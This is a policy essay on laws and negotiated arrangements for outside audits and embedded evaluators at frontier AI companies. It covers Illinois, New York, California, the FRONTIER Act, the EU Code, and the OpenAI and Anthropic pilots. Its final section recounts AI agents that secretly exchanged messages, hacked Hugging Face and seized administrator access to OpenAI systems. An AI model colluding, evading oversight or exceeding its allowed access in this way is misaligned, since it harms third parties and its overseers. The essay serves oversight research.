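| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years | Continuous assessment; materials, records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report, at least every six months | US attorney general and states that opt in; up to $1 million a day | Bill |

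### Disclosure in California and New York

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For each new model, the developer must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that none were.

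The law offers an indirect route to outside testing. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, so if it promises in the framework to give evaluators access before each major release, that promise is enforceable. The risk of a fine might also lead a cautious lawyer to advise the company to promise less.

State officials see a little more than the public does. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they write the summary themselves. They must also report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger this duty. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition.

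Both states considered going further, but neither state's final law required an audit. The New York bill originally required large developers to hire auditors and report to the attorney general every year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's working group on frontier AI had recommended third-party audits, and called transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare".

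New York did create a stronger enforcer. Fees on developers will fund an office that can issue rules as well as enforce the law, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law doesn't cover companies that only host or build on other firms' models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

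### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) called its requirement for a yearly independent audit the first in the country, and reported lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that some duties, including the audits and publishing a safety framework, start a year later.

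The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with its duties on risk management and disclosure, explain any material departures, and assess its internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so a reader should be able to tell whether the auditor examined documents or logs.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) stresses that these audits measure companies against their own standards. The Illinois law lists subjects that every framework must address, including the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight, but it lets each company decide how demanding its framework is. An auditor can test a promise to monitor every internal agent, but has almost nothing to test if the framework only promises "appropriate monitoring". The law also requires auditors to follow generally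 accepted auditing standards, but Goyal and colleagues list the lack of clear standards among the main problems of AI auditing.

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the law, but the access clause doesn't mention interviews, live systems or computing power. An auditor who wanted to run a model 30,000 times to look for a rare behaviour would have to persuade the company, or eventually a court, that those runs count as materials. The company can also insist that the auditor read everything on its premises, and can forbid note-taking and copying.

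The attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, receives the same redacted report as the public. Officials can request access to the report, but the company may redact that copy too. The company must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version. A court could presumably order the company to produce that version, but an official who suspects that a redaction hides a violation has no quick way to check.

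### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill's yearly compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one but would improve access by letting the auditor question staff and examine systems as well as read materials. Companies would also send the Commerce Department unredacted copies of the documents they publish with redactions.

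The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. This second check would be much harder to pass, because a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still fail. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable method for weighing medical advances, for example, against a small chance of mass death. Each verifier would have to propose its own methods when applying for a licence, so much would depend on the official who approves them.

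The procedure leaves the company little opportunity to bury a bad result:

1. The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, and must describe any material limit on its access.
2. The company has 14 days to explain how it will correct the problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a redacted version. If federal or participating state officials think a redaction goes too far, they can have the Commerce Department review it.

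Under the bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

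The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit and transparency duties for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets, so the Illinois audits could be blocked before the first one starts. That would be a good trade for anyone who wants deeper audits, provided Congress passes the federal version unchanged. LegiScan still showed the bill in committee on 9 September, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported a week later that no AI bill approved in committee had reached the House floor. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

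### Europe's law and code

The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes a model poses that risk above a computing threshold one-tenth of the American one. The requirement to use outside evaluators is in the Code of Practice rather than the Act. Companies can sign the Code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

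Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with adequate access and time. They can skip this if the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They can also skip it if they searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company initially decides whether either exception applies, so a series of supposedly minor updates could go a long time without an outside test.

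The Code is more specific about access after release. Signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. None of the American laws mentions any of these.

If documents don't show whether a company complies, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can also evaluate the model directly or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and fine a company that refuses. The Act doesn't define "appropriate", so a company could easily dispute whether the word covers activations or fine-tuning.

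### The US government's access before release

The US government arranged access for itself without a statute. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, and companies may not feel free to refuse the government access.

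The framework's text is secret. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had urged the White House to publish it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

Some secrecy about the government's tests is easy to defend, since the details could help a company prepare for them or show an attacker where to look. There seems to be less reason to hide which companies take part, whether officials get a model's weights or only an interface, and what happens after a bad result. Until the public knows these things, a statement that the government tested a model before release should reassure people very little.

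### Two older audit laws

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, shows how an audit law can fail. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check them for bias each year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

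Few employers published anything. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that applicants should receive. The rest may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law. Enforcement did little to resolve this. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and, in December 2025, reported at least 17 potential cases.

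For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked in the field and learned that auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors who build the tools. The law required an audit without giving the auditor strong rights of access.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit, let the auditor see all relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain what it will change. The Commission, not the companies, decides which services are covered, and it can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

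The platforms began publishing audit reports in late 2024, and large accounting firms wrote most of them. The reports are numerous, but they have weaknesses. The law is vague in places, and some auditors judged a platform against definitions that the platform had supplied. Some also gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were probably the duties readers cared about most.

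The Illinois law, like the European one, covers a small and fairly obvious set of companies, so it should avoid the silence with which companies responded to Local Law 144. But its fines are far smaller than Europe's, and its auditors will face the same temptation to accept the company's definitions.

### Testing without an invitation

These laws mostly provide for auditors hired by a company or officials sent by a government. Researchers also find flaws using ordinary accounts, but they often have to break a company's rules to do it. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety test may require. The company can then close the account, even if it belongs to a researcher. Midjourney, an image generator company, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was testing how readily its model reproduced scenes from films.

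The legal risk is harder to measure. American researchers worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a section of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a test for bias or dangerous medical advice may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting research on generative AI from the ban on bypassing locks. It reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

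*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, a university or another outside body could decide who qualifies, and anyone whose account the company closed could appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

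Several AI companies have promised not to sue over conventional security research. OpenAI extended its promise to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Cohere began to allow stress tests and adversarial attacks on its models, but made no explicit legal promise. Fewer companies protect researchers from account bans. For many researchers this protection matters more, because a ban can abruptly end a project.

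The EU's Code goes furthest, because signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who test a model after release, provided the evaluators avoid disrupting the service, don't misuse sensitive data and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the promise appears to cover only evaluators the company has admitted, not someone who tests the model through an ordinary paid account. The Digital Services Act has a better model for people the company hasn't admitted, because researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. None of the AI laws in the table has equivalent rules on researcher access.

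### Arguments over compulsory access

The best argument for requiring access by law is that, when access is voluntary, developers with weak safeguards have the most reason to refuse an auditor. A developer that accepts bears the expense and embarrassment of an audit, while competitors that refuse avoid both. A legal duty puts them all in the same position. It also lets an auditor insist on seeing something without fearing that the company will replace it the next year, although a company that chooses and pays its auditor still has some power to do so.

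Industry critics object to the burden of audits. One complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* of an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the federal bill. The fees are a weak objection. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a basic audit at up to $600,000, which is at most 0.12% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that Illinois would audit. Staff time may cost more, but the yearly audits needn't delay a release. Neither Illinois nor the federal bill requires an audit before a model is released, so a company could train, release and replace a model between two audits.

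A more thorough audit costs $1 million or more by the same estimates, and the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million. A company there could find it cheaper to skip the audit and pay the fine, at least once. The federal bill's daily fines would remove that incentive.

Secrecy is a more serious objection. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary access through an interface to work out a model's design, extract its training data and train copies of it. Deeper access exposes more, and each additional auditor is another possible source of leaks. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal and a larger number of independent auditors who see less. On-site review reduces the risk of leaks, and a ban on notes reduces it further, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding a year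 later. The federal bill handles this better because it would require licensed verifiers to keep their supporting material for at least five years.

The shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest problem to solve by law. The EU's Code excuses companies that can't find an evaluator, and under the FRONTIER Act, the compliance period for the largest developers would begin only after the government had licensed a verifier with the capacity to take on a client. The Act would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. That might attract firms that could never insure themselves against such a claim, but it would leave most victims unable to sue a careless verifier. Such a verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected and it had given no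 warning.

Illinois has no such exception. From January 2028, every large frontier developer there will need an auditor that has employed or contracted experts in frontier safety. If the few specialist groups are busy or unwilling, companies will probably turn to accounting firms, as the platforms did in Europe. An accounting firm can confirm that a safety committee met and signed the required form, but it would need outside help to judge whether the committee's tests could catch a scheming model.

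## Negotiating access inside a company

In the autumn of 2026, no American law yet required frontier developers to admit auditors, so the evaluators who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI needed the companies' permission. The companies could therefore set conditions, which largely determined what the evaluators could find out.

### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. A company's promise to slow down gives little assurance if only the company can check whether it is keeping it. The essay therefore proposed that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of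 its models and their training. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent.

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. According to NPR, details of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face had already shaken the field.

Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside banks alongside the staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison, arguing that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The point about authority seems right, since a bank can't remove its supervisor after a bad report, and it applies equally to the evaluators at OpenAI. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles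 for legislation, but a pledge gives evaluators no legal right to stay.

The pledges also did not specify which employees' access the evaluators should get. A new engineer on a product team may be unable to open any training runs, while a senior safety researcher may be able to search all of them. A company could give evaluators the new engineer's level of access and truthfully call it employee-like.

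### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including 2024 Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Forum is a coalition of groups that test AI systems. Its members include METR, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

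The signatories proposed a much clearer benchmark than the pledges did. They wanted evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk candidly and one to one with relevant staff. They accepted an exception for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

They set four other conditions:

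- Evaluators should be independent of the company and keep editorial control.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter.
- The company should not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by leaving them without funds.

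David Duvenaud, who once led an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic, signed the letter. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*) that companies should not be "grading their own homework" and that evaluators need both deep access and protection from retaliation. Without that protection, deep access can leave an evaluator with more to lose by displeasing the company.

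Some signatories, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, work for organisations that want this access, so the letter was partly an opening position in a negotiation. Its benchmark is still good because both sides can check it. The company can list everything its own risk team can open, and the evaluators can mark the items they can't open.

OpenAI set out its own priorities four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it manages the risks of an activity adequately. A safety case lists specific, testable claims, the assumptions behind them and the risk that remains. OpenAI expected assessors to divide the work by expertise. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions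 in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions. They would have grey-box access to test safeguards against misuse.

This is a sensible way to organise audits because it starts from the claims, but it differs from what Altman had promised ten days earlier. An employee has standing access and can look into something odd without first showing that it belongs to an agreed question.

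### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino counted six company signatories (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The Accord covers internal monitoring, outside review and oversight by company boards, but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Basu summarised its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

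Anthropic describes the relevant promise as one to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which is far less than giving them employee-like access. A company could probably keep that promise by paying an accounting firm to spend two weeks reading its safety policies.

The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its first embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but he noticed that OpenAI hadn't mentioned Altman's earlier, stronger pledge and feared the company was retreating from it. An evaluator negotiating with a company should settle early which promise the company thinks it is keeping.

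### Five arrangements compared

Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware and a workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). This level of access is close to the benchmark in the open letter. OpenAI instead made a separate arrangement for each of its four assessors.

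| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | Main materials |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Anthropic's assessments of risk, starting with how far AI speeds up its research | Internal tools and systems; the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report; other non-public data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; related training data and test results; records of changes to training; approved staff |
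| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety case documents |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
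| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, which it helps to monitor and debug | The models' internal workings, through Goodfire's own software |

METR had also recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, and the two have provisionally agreed on another such assessment.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience and will use the findings to make improvements, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it doesn't amount to an outside check on OpenAI's claims.

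METR's assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, but METR has a lot of freedom in how it investigates that run. It can choose what to look for, change its searches as it goes, and design new experiments to bring out bad behaviour. It can also follow up on surprises, which is probably the greatest practical advantage of working inside a company. But OpenAI could change its methods for the next run, and METR would need a new agreement to find out whether the same problems came back.

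Apollo Research has to answer broad questions from narrow material. One claim it is supposed to check is that training gave the model no incentive to undermine its developers' control. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo could refute the claim by finding such an incentive in that part, but if it finds none, another part of the training could still have created one.

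All of these agreements refer to "selected" material, so it matters who selects it. Suppose a company has 50 internal tests, five of them have a serious flaw, and the evaluators have time to review ten. If they choose the ten at random, they have about a 69% chance of including at least one flawed test. If the company chooses, the chance could be anything, including zero, and the evaluators can't calculate it. Similarly, for transcripts, the calculation in which 30,000 clean runs give reasonable confidence about a rare behaviour doesn't apply if somebody else picked the runs. This matters even when the company is honest, because staff naturally offer the tests they are proudest of. Evaluators can protect themselves by asking for a full index and drawing the sample themselves.

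Broad access has produced at least one useful disagreement. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the private version of its August report along with extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public report could have suspected this, but they would have had little evidence for it.

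EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The six METR employees can read only a tiny share of what a frontier developer produces, so they have to know where to look. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

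### What the company is protecting

Anthropic treats details of its computing power and training as commercial secrets that it can't publish. An evaluator embedded in the company may see these details, and usually also works for other AI companies or hopes to.

Evaluators can also become targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second they systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But an organisation with dozens of staff can hardly defend itself as well as the companies it evaluates, so an attacker who wants a developer's secrets may try the evaluator first.

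Companies mostly respond with contracts, vetting and control of equipment.

Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements that can be very broad. In the sample clauses that OpenAI published in November 2025, confidential information includes the evaluator's own work, the terms of the contract, and nearly everything the evaluator learns about the company, so evaluators need permission even to tell readers what conditions they worked under. One of the samples lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. A year after OpenAI published the samples, Apollo and Transluce were both able to publish their main terms before they had any results, which is an improvement.

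OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who works on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's general security rules for suppliers, which aren't specific to evaluators, also require suppliers to verify their workers' identities, secure their laptops and allow ad hoc security checks. Suppliers can't use staff in comprehensively sanctioned countries or areas of active armed conflict.

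Some vetting is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could use it to keep out critics. Transluce's agreement reduces this risk by listing what OpenAI can screen for, though one listed item, "conflicts of interest", is broad enough to cover a researcher who once signed a petition against the company. Evaluators should ask for written reasons for any rejection, and should be able to publish how many people the company turned down.

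Anthropic supplies METR's hardware and workspace. OpenAI gives Transluce on-site devices, temporary desks and the computing power it needs, and lets it run some of its own tools and tests on the available models. When evaluators work on the company's machines, the company's data doesn't have to leave them, so a breach of the evaluator's own network would expose much less.

When evaluators work on laptops the company administers, it can also usually see what they open and search for, even if it didn't ask for this. Staff could learn which problem the evaluators are close to finding and prepare an explanation before anyone asks for one. They could also read the evaluators' private tests, which might then end up in training data. An agreement can limit this by specifying who may read the evaluators' activity logs and for what purpose. For instance, it could let security staff check the logs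 for signs of theft but bar the teams under review from reading them.

Controlling equipment does little to protect a training method that an evaluator understands and can remember. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include cooling-off periods, which could help if they delay evaluators' moves between rival companies.

Requiring evaluators to work on site limits what they can take away, but hinders the audit relatively little. The company should have to give a stronger reason for restrictions that limit what evaluators can learn, such as a ban on reading internal messages.

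### The dispute over colleagues and messages

Most of the criticism of OpenAI's pilots concerns access to staff rather than to models. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that the assessors' scopes were very narrow. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

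Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, such as a test that a team quietly dropped. Internal messages are useful for a similar reason, because they may contain overruled objections that the finished safety case leaves out.

The approval rule is hard to justify as protection for secrets. The assessors have already passed a security check, signed a confidentiality agreement and gained access to unreleased models, so another conversation adds little risk. The rule might also be meant to stop engineers from revealing unrelated product plans, or from giving mistaken accounts of other people's work that the assessors would then repeat. But OpenAI already has a separate rule against repeating mistaken accounts, which bars Apollo from publishing unconfirmed statements from employees.

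The rule about unapproved employees probably does the most harm. It prevents them from having a serious conversation with an assessor unless the company knows they want to talk, and the people with the most worrying information may be the least willing to let it know. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One was METR's technical contact for it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned afterwards, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues had become afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal a month before. OpenAI disputes their account and told the Associated Press that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, even an approved employee who has followed the story has a reason to hesitate before talking to an evaluator.

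The case for restricting Slack is stronger. Company messages contain legal advice, medical news, gossip and plans for products that have nothing to do with the audit. Many employees would resent an outsider reading all of it, and might move their frank discussions elsewhere. But these concerns only justify limiting access. OpenAI could let assessors search the channels where staff discussed the training run under review, and exclude private messages. That would be a good second request for an evaluator who expects to be refused full access.

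OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

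Ahmad's description may well be accurate, since outsiders have rarely, if ever, had access to the checkpoints and transcripts of a leading company's largest training run. Beginning with a pilot is also reasonable, because neither side knows yet which rules will cause trouble. The lack of standards is a weaker defence. The open letter had offered minimum conditions two months earlier, and Altman's pledge didn't depend on a standard existing.

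The assessors themselves acknowledge the limits of this access. Transluce wrote before starting that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee, and called the pilot a first step. Apollo has said that its terms fall short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite conclusion. Transluce and Apollo accepted the work anyway, presumably because they expected to learn more inside than outside and hoped for better terms next time.

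Accepting limited access carries some risk, because a company can announce that four respected organisations are examining its models, and most people who hear this will never read the terms. Apollo and Transluce have reduced this risk about as far as an evaluator can by describing the limits publicly at the start. It would be worse if careful evaluators refused all imperfect access and left the work to firms with lower standards.

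Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't agreed on the details. If the terms are similar to those of the first pilot, OpenAI will find it harder to say that the pilot's restrictions were only a starting point.

### Asking for more access

No access agreement can list everything evaluators will need, because part of their job is to find things they didn't know about. The procedure for requesting more access is therefore as important as the initial list.

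Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. If OpenAI withholds the records of one test, readers will know which test it was, and some will assume the records are damaging.

Reporting refusals works only if the company gives a clear answer. Auditors can easily report a refusal, but a request that stays "under review" until the last week of the audit is harder to describe fairly, and the company can truthfully say that it never refused. A deadline for responding solves most of the problem, provided the agreement treats silence as a refusal.

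Transluce can take disagreements about access or other conditions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, so somebody with authority over the company will see the evidence even if the public can't.

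The weakness of this process is that it can take too long. If the contact, the executives and the committee each take a week to answer, one dispute uses up half of a six-week pilot. Transluce's pilot begins in early December, so it also includes Christmas and New Year. In a short project, evaluators would be better off with a named committee member they can call on the first day, and a promise that time spent on open disputes won't count toward the project's length.

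The committee can press OpenAI's executives, but its power is also limited, because it belongs to the company being assessed and its members may depend on those executives for most of what they know. Direct contact with evaluators partly corrects that dependence, since a board member who hears only from management that an assessment went smoothly will have few questions to ask.

### Terms to settle before work starts

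Evaluators have the most bargaining power before they sign. Once the company has announced their names, leaving is awkward for both sides, and the company has already benefited from their reputation. If evaluators can't get every term they want, they should probably put the right to report refusals first, because it pressures the company to honor the other terms. The right to choose their own samples should come second. Companies can often grant it with little risk to security, and without it a clean result means very little.

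| Term | What to agree | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The claims, models, training runs and dates that the work covers | The material keeps shrinking, but the company's public description of the project stays the same |
| Benchmark | The internal job whose access the evaluators should match | Staff send extracts and screenshots instead of letting evaluators open the system |
| Samples | A full index of tests and transcripts, from which the evaluators choose | The company picks the examples or can't say how many exist |
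| Models | Exact versions and checkpoints, including internal-only models, with raw chains of thought | The model changes during the work, or an important checkpoint turns out to be unavailable |
| Equipment | The evaluators' right to use their own tools, and limits on who can read their activity logs | Staff arrive with answers to questions that nobody has asked yet |
| Messages | The channels that evaluators can search, and the private material they can't | Evaluators learn about important decisions only from polished summaries |
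| Approval of evaluators | Permitted grounds for rejection, written reasons and a deadline | The company turns down its critics or gives no reason |
| Contact with employees | Private conversations that staff can start themselves, with a written promise not to punish them | A manager attends every interview, or no employee ever approaches the evaluators |
| Changes of scope | A shared log of requests, with silence counting as refusal after a fixed number of days | Requests stay "under review" until the project is nearly over |
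| Escalation | A named board member whom evaluators can reach directly | Executives pass on the evaluators' concerns in their own words |
| Early ending | A notice period, and the right to keep and report the work done so far | The company brings up termination soon after an unwelcome finding |
| Reporting limits | The right to tell the public what the company refused | The company wants to edit the sentence that describes the refusal |

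## Investigating an incident from outside

After an incident, evaluators have to negotiate access while the company is still repairing the damage and evidence may be disappearing. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI and METR agreed on how METR would investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and METR's team began work at OpenAI's offices that evening. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work in enough detail for readers to judge how each restriction affected the investigation.

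### The break-in

On 7 July, OpenAI began giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can exploit a particular software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

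OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, well before the attack. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some evaluations, made repairs and resumed three days later. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems. They eventually gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*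 (2026).

### The conditions, checked against METR's report

Goyal and colleagues call METR's work the sole external investigation and list its conditions, which METR's report confirms: three researchers, six days at OpenAI's offices, seven agreed questions, no ability to query the main model, and OpenAI's right to redact any non-public information. Whether it was the sole external investigation depends on what counts as one, because OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

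Two of the researchers worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

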